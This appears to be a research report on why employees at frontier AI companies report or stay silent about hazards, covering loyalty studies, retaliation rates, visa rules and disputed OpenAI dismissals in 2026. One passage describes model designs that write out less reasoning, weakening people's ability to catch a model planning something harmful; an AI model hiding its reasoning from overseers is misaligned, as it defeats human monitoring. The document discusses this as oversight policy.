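The link between stock options and employee silence probably holds at frontier AI companies for reports of misleading accounts, though its size will differ because employees there have much more money at stake than most of the staff Call and colleagues studied. Confidence in this prediction should be low, since the study doesn't establish that options caused the silence. The link is untested for reports of dangerous models, because nobody knows how much such a report would lower a company's value.

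The findings on rewards in securities law apply to AI employees who report that their company deceived investors, where the penalty could be large enough to outweigh the loss of shares. They probably do not apply to reports under SB 53 or to reports of lawful but dangerous releases, because no law pays an award for those.

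## Loyalty to the mission

Loyalty partly explains why an employee who could lose millions may report a hazard anyway, while one with nothing to lose may keep quiet. At a frontier AI company, employees can be loyal to their colleagues, to the company, or to its stated mission.

### Three loyalties

Suppose a tester discovers that her team leader signed off on a safety test that nobody ran. Loyalty to him gives her a reason to say nothing or to speak only to him, while loyalty to the company gives her a reason to get the test run before anyone outside hears about it. But BYU Marriott School's *Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love* describes research in which love for a company and eagerness to please its bosses made employees more likely to act unethically on its behalf.

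Loyalty to the mission can lead an employee to report her company or to stay silent. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. An employee who concludes that the company has abandoned this mission may see telling a regulator as the loyal thing to do. But she could believe in the mission just as strongly and stay silent, perhaps to keep her influence over the next decision or because she fears that a scandal would help a less careful rival. Anthropic has publicly defended building frontier models with a similar argument, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be among the leaders.

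Psychologists have usually described whistleblowing as a conflict between loyalty and fairness. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that it is also a conflict between loyalties to narrower and wider groups, and that reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to may make reporting easier. AI companies already say their work is meant to benefit humanity, the widest such group. But an employee who thinks her company is humanity's best hope may see no difference between protecting the company and protecting humanity.

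### Experiments on fairness and loyalty

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) tested whether people who put fairness above loyalty are more willing to report wrongdoing. They defined fairness as treating everyone equally and loyalty as favouring one's own group. They recruited participants online for five studies. In the first three, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the offender were a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative.

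| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | Answered questions about their values and rated the offences | Preferring fairness went with more willingness to report (correlation 0.28) |
| 142 | Wrote short essays in favour of fairness or of loyalty, then rated the offences | 4.98 after fairness essays, 4.47 after loyalty essays |
| 151 | Did the same, but believed that the essays belonged to a separate study | 4.67 against 4.30 |
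| 135 | Described a time when they had or had not reported someone they knew | Coders found fairness among the reasons in 72% of decisions to report and 5% of decisions not to |
| 157 | Wrote about fairness or loyalty among online workers, then judged another worker's poor work | 4.36 against 3.72 on a seven-point scale of willingness to report the worker |

The essays shifted the average by between 0.36 and 0.47 standard deviations. In the last study, where the shift was 0.37, a random person from the fairness group would be more willing to report than a random person from the loyalty group about 60 per cent of the time. The effect is modest, and only the last study measured an act rather than an intention or a memory. Participants in that study lost nothing by reporting, and the other worker was fictitious. Waytz, Dungan and Young warned in a newspaper article about the research that a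 five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets.

The effect depended heavily on who the offender was. In the study of 142 people, the essays made a difference of 0.88 points when the offender was a relative, 0.69 for a friend and only 0.11 for a stranger. Loyalty to colleagues should therefore matter most to the tester with the dishonest team leader, especially if they have worked closely together for years, and less to an employee who objects to a decision by executives she has never met.

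### Moral concerns among federal employees

The best evidence from real workplaces comes from the 2010 survey of US federal employees. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, grouped the people who had seen wrongdoing by whom they had told. Of the 3,677 in their sample who answered that question, 1,764 (48 per cent) had told someone able to act, such as a supervisor or a member of Congress. Another 1,312 had told nobody, and 601 had told only friends, relatives, co-workers or some unspecified person. The 48 per cent figure is near the middle of the 33 to 65 per cent range that the survey's published totals allow.

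Dungan and colleagues then compared the 1,764 who reported with the 1,312 who did not on 14 characteristics at once, including fear of reprisal, job satisfaction, the fairness of the agency and two moral concerns, loyalty and concern for others. Concern for others was the strongest predictor. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting (the number who reported divided by the number who did not) by 1.32. Each extra point on the loyalty scale multiplied them by 0.88. From the average reporting rate of 57 per cent in this comparison, one more point of concern for others would raise the rate to about 64 per cent, and one more point of loyalty would lower it to about 54 per cent.

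The two scales measured different things, which matters for AI companies. The loyalty scale measured how much people would worry about getting someone in trouble, harming the agency's reputation, damaging relations with co-workers or seeming disloyal, so it mixes loyalty to colleagues with loyalty to the organisation. The scale for concern for others comes close to measuring loyalty to a purpose, since three of its five statements were about valuing public service or being prepared to make enormous sacrifices "for the good of the agency". Federal employees devoted to their agency's purpose therefore seem to have reported more, even though they cared about the agency.

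However, a federal agency has no competitor that gains when a scandal damages it. The survey can't show what devoted employees do when they believe that speaking out will help a more reckless rival.

The survey also asked people about their values after they had decided whether to report, so their decision could have affected their answers. For example, someone who had just reported her manager would readily agree with a statement about standing up for other people's rights despite ridicule. To avoid this bias, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 other US workers about their values before revealing that the survey was about whistleblowing. The two moral concerns were the only significant predictors of whether these workers said they would report, and loyalty was a slightly stronger predictor. However, this second survey measured intentions rather than real behaviour. Among the federal employees,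 the effect of loyalty became marginal once the researchers allowed for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was, while concern for others still predicted reporting.

The 150 workers were also poor judges of what drives reporting. They ranked concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh out of the 14 factors, and put protection from reprisal and fear of reprisal among the top three. If AI employees make the same mistake, a poll asking what would persuade them to speak will overstate the importance of legal protection and understate that of moral concerns.

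Neither moral concern predicted whether people reported inside or outside the agency, but this is a weak test because only 359 people had gone outside. The data are compatible with anything from a 6 per cent decrease to a 45 per cent increase in the odds of going outside for each additional point of concern for others. Employees who thought their agency was fair, and those whose agency had taught them about their rights, were more likely to report inside. The 359 were 10 per cent of the people who had seen wrongdoing. This is higher than the 1.8 to 6.2 per cent used earlier, mainly because the 10 per cent includes people who told a union representative.

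### Complaining, leaving and waiting

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) offers a theory of when people complain. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave or speak up. If leaving is easy, they tend to leave, and the people who care most about quality often go first, so the organisation loses its best critics. Loyal members stay longer and have more reason to complain in the hope of improvement. Managers take complaints more seriously from people they know could leave. People stay and say nothing when they expect matters to improve without them, or when leaving is hard and complaining seems pointless.

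AI researchers are a good test because they can easily find other work, often at a company with a similar stated purpose. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 after long disagreements with the company's leaders. Within weeks he had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". OpenAI lost an experienced internal critic, as Hirschman would have predicted.

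But unvested shares make leaving expensive even for people who can easily find another job. Hirschman's theory would predict more departures where employees have already sold their shares, and more internal complaints where they have not. Companies publish neither figure, so outsiders cannot check this prediction.

Hirschman also noticed a complication that fits AI closely. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer suffers from its faults, but if an organisation's failures harm everyone, its members still suffer from them after leaving. Members may also fear that leaving will make the failures worse. They can come to believe that they must stay to prevent a disaster, and this belief grows stronger as the organisation deteriorates. Hirschman also discussed American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their superiors could tolerate a known dissenter because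 everyone could predict and discount what he would say.

Staying silent to keep influence can be reasonable if the influence is real. Suppose a researcher expects her company to make 12 decisions over the next three years that each matter as much as the release that worries her now. She thinks her presence makes each one 10 percentage points more likely to go well, so she expects staying to lead to 1.2 more good decisions. An external report would have a 30 per cent chance of stopping the release and, as in the earlier example about shares, a 24 per cent chance of getting her dismissed.

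**expected gain from reporting = 0.30 good decisions**

**expected loss of influence = 0.24 × 1.2 = 0.29 good decisions**

She has almost no reason to prefer either course. If her presence really makes only a 5-point difference, the expected loss falls to 0.14 and she should report. Nobody measures her influence, and since she has shares and friends at the company, she is likely to overestimate it. If she also thinks a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model, stopping the release is worth less to her and she is more likely to stay silent.

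An internal report usually risks much less of her influence and gives a rival nothing, so both arguments for silence are mainly arguments against reporting outside the company.

### What AI employees say about it

Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be "the best place in the world to do this research", and that safety had since "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions". Both describe a gap between a company's purpose and its conduct. The form of loyalty most likely to lead employees to report is loyalty to a purpose they think their company is failing to follow.

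Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a different reason for leaving Google in 2023. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he said had acted very responsibly. Loyalty to the company had apparently limited what he said while he worked there. Neel Nanda, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter while working at Google DeepMind, said he had nothing he wanted to warn about there.

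None of the four reported a specific hidden hazard, so their statements are evidence of why people leave or sign, and only indirectly of why people blow the whistle. Public statements also over-represent people who leave. Someone who stays to keep her influence has good reason not to say so, because her managers would trust her less. The best indication of what those who stay think is Mills's report of widespread doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI about releasing their most powerful models. Many of the doubters were presumably still working on those models.

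### When payment displaces moral motives

If moral motives drive many reports, offering money might weaken those motives, an effect researchers call motivational crowding. According to ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018), a large reward can replace a person's own reasons for acting.

*The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) compared monetary rewards with legal protection, a duty to report, and liability for failing to report, using experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. In some cases, offering a reward reduced reporting. This was a risk mainly when people already felt strongly that the conduct was wrong, while money was more useful when they did not.

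This result applies to a researcher who took her job because of its purpose and believes that a concealed danger threatens the public. She may be willing to report without payment, and a reward could make her disclosure look like a bid for money to her colleagues and perhaps to herself. A reward might well persuade an accountant at the same company to report a misleading revenue figure he has no strong feelings about, since the result doesn't apply to him.

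Other experiments suggest that the problem is limited. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which rewards made whistleblowing significantly more likely without substantially weakening the motives that came from expecting others' approval or disapproval. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017), as summarised by ASIS International, found that a reward scheme raised the expected rate of reporting overall but lowered it for frauds too small to qualify. A scheme with a minimum like the SEC's would pay nothing for a report of a lawful but dangerous AI release, and might make such reports less likely.

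Rewards for external reports could also draw people away from internal ones. Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, asked US adults to imagine working for a carmaker whose cars illegally emit harmful gases. He also measured how much weight they gave to other people's welfare and compared "prosocial" participants, who gave it a lot, with "individualistic" ones.

| Response | Prosocial | Individualistic |
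|---|---|---|
| Would probably report inside the company | 87.0% | 72.7% |
| Would probably report to an enforcement authority | 80.6% | 63.6% |
| Would always report inside, even if this cost them a reward | 61.1% | 45.5% |

These are stated intentions, so the levels are far too high, but the differences are informative. People with more concern for others were more likely to say they would report by both routes, and money was less likely to draw them away from internal reporting. Of those who would not otherwise have gone to the authority, 73 per cent said that $200,000 would change their minds. The AI employee with $3 million in unvested shares faced an expected loss of $720,000, so $200,000 would leave her $520,000 short. She might see money that replaces lost shares as compensation rather than a reward, which would make it less likely to displace her moral motives, but nobody has tested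 this.

### Two predictions and how to tell them apart

A forecaster could reasonably predict that employees devoted to a company's mission will report more concerns, both internally and to outsiders. She could also predict that they will raise more concerns internally but report fewer to outsiders. Both predictions imply more internal reports, so only the number of external reports can distinguish them.

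Among federal employees who reported wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, about 20 per cent went outside their agency, including to a union. The share among AI employees should be at least as high if devotion to the mission raises all reporting, but much lower if it keeps disagreements within the company. Fear of being identified or losing equity also discourages external reports, so a low share alone would not show that loyalty was responsible.

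A better study would compare people who saw similar hazards and hold similar amounts of stock but differ in their attachment to the mission. An anonymous survey like AIWI's could ask why people took the job, what they had seen and whom they had told. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between external reporting rates of 2 and 4 per cent, researchers would need about 1,100 witnesses in each group, so they would probably have to combine data from several companies and years.

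Researchers would need fewer cases to study whether employees report internally before they report externally. In the federal survey, 272 of the 359 people who reported externally (76 per cent) had also reported internally, whereas only half of the famous whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker made their first report internally. If loyalty to the mission makes employees keep disputes within the company, nearly all external reports from AI companies should follow a long internal dispute, and they should become more common after a company visibly departs from its stated purpose. If loyalty instead makes employees more willing to speak to anyone, some current employees who still trust their managers should report to regulators early.

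The finding that loyalty to colleagues and employers discourages reporting applies to frontier AI companies, but the size of the effect will differ. It is probably largest in small teams whose members would be reporting each other. Concern for the public should also make AI employees more likely to report internally, as it did among federal employees. Its effect on external reports is untested among employees who believe such reports would benefit a less careful rival, so a forecaster should not adjust the expected rate of external reports because of the mission. Hirschman's theory fits the researchers who moved from OpenAI to a rival, but its prediction about internal complaints is also untested because there are no counts of them. Feldman and Lobel's result applies only to employees who already feel morally bound to report, and it will matter only if a law offers them money.

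## Dismissal, blacklisting and visas

An employee who reports her company risks losing her job, whatever her motive. If she loses it while working on a visa, she may also have to leave the country.

### How often employers retaliate

Beri and Baker found that employers had retaliated against 17 to 20 of their 30 famous whistleblowers, or 57 to 67 per cent. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37 per cent, followed by unjust dismissal, at 20 to 30 per cent. At least four people received death threats. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large US companies. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties.

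Surveys of ordinary employees give much more varied results. In the 2010 survey by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, about a third of the federal employees who thought someone had identified them as the source said they then faced reprisals or threats. The share was about the same in 1992. Since 57.5 per cent of those who told anyone were not identified, roughly 14 per cent of all who spoke up faced reprisals or threats. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2021 report gives far higher rates for US employees who had reported misconduct, at 79 per cent in 2020 and 44 per cent in 2017.

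| Source | Who is in the denominator | Share who said they suffered retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker | 30 famous whistleblowers | 57–67% (dismissed: 20–30%) |
| Dyck, Morse and Zingales | Named employees who exposed a corporate fraud | 82% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2020 | US employees who reported misconduct | 79% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2017 | US employees who reported misconduct | 44% |
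| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Federal employees identified as the source | about 33% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | All federal employees who told anyone | about 14% |

Retaliation rates among famous whistleblowers are high partly because retaliation helps to make people famous. Someone who loses her job is more likely to sue and give interviews. Suppose that employers retaliate against 200 of 1,000 whistleblowers, that 5 per cent of those 200 become famous, and that only 1 per cent of the other 800 do. The famous group would then consist of 10 people who suffered retaliation and 8 who did not. A study of famous cases would find a rate of 56 per cent, although the true rate was 20 per cent.

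Employers also can't single out someone they haven't identified. Nearly all the famous whistleblowers spoke under their own names, while most of the federal employees stayed unidentified, some because they had told only a relative or a friend.

The surveys also rely on employees to judge their managers' motives. Someone who misses a promotion after making a report often can't know why. The rise in the initiative's retaliation figure from 44 to 79 per cent in three years is probably too large to reflect a real change in how managers behave. The initiative later lowered the 2020 reporting rate it had published in the same edition as the 79 per cent figure, so that figure also deserves caution.

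A forecaster mainly needs the chance that a company dismisses a whistleblower it has identified. The earlier example about shares assumed 60 per cent, but even among famous whistleblowers the dismissal rate was only 20 to 30 per cent. That rate would reduce the expected loss on $3 million of unvested shares from $720,000 to between $240,000 and $360,000. For an employee who tells her manager about a broken rule, the chance is probably a few per cent. But an employee of an AI company who shares confidential results with an outsider gives the company a contractual reason to dismiss her, and no survey measures how often companies use it. An estimate of 30 to 60 per cent seems reasonable for employees identified as having reported to outsiders.

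### When losing a job costs less

If fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet, they should report more when being fired would cost them less money. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested this in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021) using unemployment benefits, which each US state sets and changes on its own schedule. Higher benefits reduce what a worker loses if her employer fires her for complaining, but they don't make her workplace more dangerous. They found that when benefits rose, workers filed more complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency.

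The result is stronger evidence than a poll because it concerns complaints that workers actually made. States may raise benefits when their economies are doing well and other jobs are plentiful, which could also explain the result. But workers lose less from dismissal when other jobs are plentiful, so this explanation would still support the idea that they complain more when they have less to lose. A more serious limit is that the result is about complaints, not uptake. Workers with less to lose may also complain about smaller matters.

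Unemployment benefits replace little of an AI researcher's pay. California has long paid at most $450 a week for up to 26 weeks. That maximum is half the pay of a warehouse worker who earns $900 a week, but only about 6 per cent of the pay of a researcher who earns $400,000 a year.

A job offer from a rival would help her much more. If she started a new job after four weeks, she would lose about $31,000 in salary, although not every employer would replace her unvested shares. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's result therefore implies that AI employees will report less when rivals hire less or avoid people who have reported their employers, and that well-known researchers, who can find work fastest, should be the most willing to speak. Nobody has tested either prediction.

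### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Balesni and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They argued that AI companies should keep this reasoning readable, because people can use it to catch a model that is planning something harmful. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new designs for models that would write out less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal against such designs. Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one in August. Balesni said that he had discussed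 it with a board member and a senior executive and, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, had shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

Korbak had a different reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had let the evaluation group METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and had put Korbak on the team working with METR, which hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak said he had communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He also said he had complained inside the company that METR would not get enough access.

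On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

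According to Common Dreams, OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. On 9 October its research leaders published a longer statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ reports that the company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

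The researchers say nobody gave them a written explanation. Korbak was told in his exit meeting that he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. Wang says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had opened one message by mistake, which she reported immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the case against Wang especially unclear.

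In their open letter, the three denied being the source of The Information's article and said that their dealings with outsiders were part of their jobs. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they defended their actions as in line with OpenAI's mission. Greenblatt also denies leaking. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* lists three recommendations the three made to OpenAI: keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its staff and other safety researchers. The three also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups.

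Both sides agree that all three worked on safety and had openly criticised the pace or direction of the work, that OpenAI dismissed them after a search for a leak, and that at least Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI also says that it strongly agrees with the letter's recommendations. The two sides disagree about whether the three disclosed anything confidential and whether their outspokenness influenced the decision. OpenAI may have legal and privacy reasons for publishing no evidence of a confidential disclosure, but outsiders can't check its account without it.

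Koch and two co-authors point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord that promised outside evaluation. The three help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the security team had examined the phones about a week before the dismissals, when nobody had yet signed the accord.

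The three were probably not whistleblowers in the sense used so far. Balesni's proposal was closer to a suggestion about future designs than to a disclosure of wrongdoing, and all three deny disclosing secrets. Korbak's complaint about METR's access comes closer to an internal report. The case is therefore better evidence of the risks of being an outspoken employee with outside contacts than of how companies treat people who report a specific hazard. It does fit the earlier reasoning about suspect pools, that known critics attract suspicion whether or not they are the source.

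### Inquiries and lawsuits

Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October about OpenAI's decision to fire "apparent whistleblowers". They asked 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three people dismissed had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. The lawmakers were in the minority and could not compel an answer, but Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas once the party takes control of the House in January 2027.

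California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The laws named in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* do not concern retaliation. The suit could still matter to the three researchers because the state can demand documents about OpenAI's safety culture, and because two of the researchers helped investigate the attack.

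By early December 2026, no lawsuit by the researchers or settlement with them had become public. They have kept speaking out. When OpenAI announced its agreements with outside assessors in November, all three criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's earlier promise, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### The executive dismissed in January

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a planned product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues link to a Wall Street Journal article that identifies the product as an "adult mode". The company said that her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee on grounds of sex. She denies this.

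As in October, the company gives a reason unrelated to safety, the employee rejects it, and the evidence is private. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. The record of an older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, supports their pessimism. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined the first three years of whistleblower complaints under the Act and found that employees won 3.6 per cent of them at the initial investigation and 6.5 per cent of the appeals. An employee who expected the law to return her job would usually have been disappointed, but the figures don't show how often employers got away with retaliation, because some of the complaints were surely unfounded and settlements are hard to count.

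### What colleagues can learn from a dismissal

A dismissal can have a chilling effect, making colleagues less willing to speak, whether or not the company was in the right. Colleagues react to the risk they perceive, and they can't see the evidence behind the dismissal.

One simple way to estimate a small risk from few cases is to add one to the number of events and two to the number of people, then divide the first by the second. Suppose that 50 employees had dealt with outside safety groups as openly as the three researchers. Before any dismissals, a colleague would put the risk at 1 in 52, or about 2 per cent. After three dismissals, she would put it at 4 in 52, or about 8 per cent. If she counted the dismissals as one decision, because OpenAI made them together, she would put it at 2 in 52, or about 4 per cent. If only 10 employees had such contacts, three dismissals counted separately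 would raise her estimate from about 8 to 33 per cent.

The size of the comparison group therefore matters as much as the dismissals, and nobody outside OpenAI knows it. The company says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The group is large for milder forms of dissent. Wang wrote that she was one of 1,386 people who had signed a petition asking the government to slow AI development, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at frontier companies. She is the only signatory known to have lost her job soon afterwards, and OpenAI denies any connection. An employee who only wants to sign a letter has little reason to change her estimate of the risk.

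Korbak said that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. Wang said in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that employees might be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. Korbak was repeating what colleagues had told him, Wang was describing her own worry, and both have an interest in the dispute. OpenAI staff had made no public comment when thezvi wrote about the dismissals. Fear would explain their silence, but so would legal advice or a belief that the company was right.

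The dismissals could also change how people report. Someone who would have argued openly in a Slack channel might instead say nothing or send an anonymous tip to the Attorney General. Either response would reduce visible dissent, and the second would increase external reports.

To measure a chilling effect, a researcher would need counts of internal reports at OpenAI and at a comparable company for several months before and after October. A fall at OpenAI alone would suggest such an effect, though OpenAI also faced a state lawsuit and admitted new assessors that autumn, which could have changed reporting. Without these counts, a forecaster can reasonably lower the estimated rate of external reports at OpenAI somewhat, but has no basis for choosing a 10 per cent cut over a 50 per cent one.

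### Finding the next job

Speaking out harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, made little difference to 23 to 40 per cent, and helped 17 to 30 per cent. Beri and Baker expect the social harm to whistleblowers to be high in AI, because the industry is small and its members know one another.

Blacklisting, in which employers refuse to hire someone because she reported a previous employer, is hard to observe because companies rarely explain why they reject an applicant. A frontier AI researcher has few similar employers to apply to. If each of four rivals has a 50 per cent chance of refusing her, and they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is about 6 per cent. If they all make the same decision, perhaps because their lawyers share a worry about leaks, that chance is 50 per cent.

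The known cases are mostly encouraging for employees who fear blacklisting. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI in public. METR has hired Greenblatt, even though OpenAI's investigators had named him as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni. But Leike had not disclosed anything confidential, and a non-profit such as METR doesn't grant valuable shares. The stated reason for a dismissal probably matters too, because a rival may be much less willing to hire someone whose last employer publicly accused her of mishandling secrets than someone dismissed for arguing too much about safety.

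### When the job carries the right to stay

Many foreign professionals in the United States hold H-1B status, for jobs that require a degree, or O-1 status, for people of extraordinary ability. In both cases an employer or agent petitions the government for a named person. H-1B status normally lasts up to six years in total, while O-1 status has no fixed limit. If the company dismisses such an employee, this is what follows:

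1. Her permission to work ends with the job. Since 2017 federal rules have allowed her a grace period of up to 60 days in the country, or less if her status expires sooner. The government can shorten it.
2. Within that time she must find a new employer to file a petition for her, apply to change to another status, or leave.
3. An H-1B holder can normally start the new job once the new employer has filed. An O-1 holder must wait for approval.

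An employee waiting for a green card, which gives permanent residence, has more to lose from dismissal. Her employer usually first obtains a certificate from the Labor Department that no suitable American worker is available, and then files an immigrant petition. She then applies for residence herself. If she loses her job early in this process, a new employer usually has to start again. If the government approved the petition at least 180 days ago, she normally keeps her place in the queue. Once her own application has been pending for 180 days, she can move to a similar job without starting again. Because of limits by country of birth, people born in India or China can wait for many years. Some leading researchers can avoid depending on an employer by petitioning for themselves.

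Similarly, in Britain, a company that sponsors someone on a Skilled Worker visa must tell the Home Office when the job ends, and the Home Office then normally shortens the visa to 60 days. The Global Talent visa, which some researchers hold, does not tie them to an employer.

Whistleblower remedies work too slowly to help dismissed employees on visas. Under the proposed federal AI bill, an employee could sue only after waiting 180 days for the Labor Department to decide the complaint, three times the 60-day grace period. Immigration rules can excuse a lapse in H-1B status after retaliation, but only for workers who reported violations of the programme's own rules on pay and conditions. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to people who help with criminal investigations. The current S visa would not suit someone who reports a dangerous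 but lawful model release.

No frontier AI company publishes the share of its staff who depend on a visa. US government counts of approved H-1B petitions mix new hires with renewals and leave out O-1 holders. The closest figure comes from the think tank MacroPolo, whose *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) examined researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers who worked at US institutions, including universities, about 63 per cent had taken their first degree outside the United States. The share on visas is well below that, because many of these researchers have since become permanent residents or citizens.

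### Two studies of workers on the wrong side of the border rules

Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie studied job changes among skilled visa holders in *How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2019), using a large national survey of US college graduates. Temporary visa holders changed employers voluntarily about as often as native-born workers with similar characteristics. But their rate of moving jumped when they obtained permanent residence, which suggests that some had been waiting for it before leaving.

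This makes visa holders look less trapped than people often assume. However, someone who changes jobs voluntarily can find the new job before leaving, while someone who is dismissed has 60 days to find one. The study is therefore better evidence about whether a visa holder can leave before she reports than about what happens if she reports first. A cautious employee on an H-1B could move to a rival and then report her old company. Moving first would delay her report and make her information older, but would not prevent her from reporting.

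Amanda Grittner and Matthew Johnson studied a harsher threat, deportation, in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*. Between 2008 and 2013 the US government introduced Secure Communities county by county. The programme checked the fingerprints of people arrested by local police against immigration records. After it reached a county, complaints to safety regulators fell and injuries rose at workplaces with many Hispanic workers.

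Many of these workers had low-paid manual jobs, and some feared deportation for themselves or their relatives because they had no legal status. An AI researcher on an O-1 visa, by contrast, has legal status, savings and probably an immigration lawyer. The study supports the idea that a threat to someone's right to stay can suppress complaints, but we can't infer from it how much a 60-day deadline would deter a well-paid professional.

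### A citizen and a visa holder

Suppose two AI company employees are considering making the same external report. Each has a 40 per cent chance of being identified and, if identified, a 30 per cent chance of being dismissed, or a 12 per cent chance overall of losing her job. Dismissal would cost either of them $500,000 in pay and shares. One is a citizen, but the other has an H-1B visa and would count having to leave the country as a further $1 million loss, including her home and her partner's job.

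After a dismissal, each has a 10 per cent chance of a suitable offer in any week. A new employer needs about two weeks to prepare a petition, so the visa holder must have an offer within about six weeks of losing her job. The chance that she gets no offer in that time is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent.

**citizen's expected loss = 0.12 × $500,000 = $60,000**

**visa holder's expected loss = 0.12 × ($500,000 + 0.53 × $1,000,000) ≈ $124,000**

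The visa roughly doubles her expected loss from speaking out. If rivals were hiring eagerly and her weekly chance of an offer was 20 per cent, she would miss the deadline only 26 per cent of the time, and her expected loss would be about $91,000. A strong job market therefore helps the visa holder more than the citizen, who gains only a shorter gap in pay.

If dismissal would also cost the visa holder and the citizen $3 million each in shares, the visa holder's expected loss would be only about 18 per cent higher. Visas should therefore matter most for employees with little equity, such as recent recruits, and for people who would find it hardest to return to their home country.

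The retaliation findings apply to frontier AI companies, though the rates will differ. These companies can and do dismiss outspoken staff, but the 57 to 67 per cent from famous cases is too high for ordinary reports. The one in three found among federal employees is a better starting point for people whom the company identifies. Few people know about each hazard, so the company is more likely to identify whoever reports it, which raises the overall risk of retaliation. The dismissals at OpenAI are consistent with a higher risk for staff who deal with outsiders, but three disputed cases can't establish a rate.

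Legal protection probably encourages less whistleblowing than its supporters hope. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that people complain more when dismissal costs them less. This should also apply to AI employees, but most laws reduce that cost only after a long dispute that the employee may lose. California's SB 53 makes such disputes easier to win than many older laws do, but nobody has yet tested whether it has led anyone to report.

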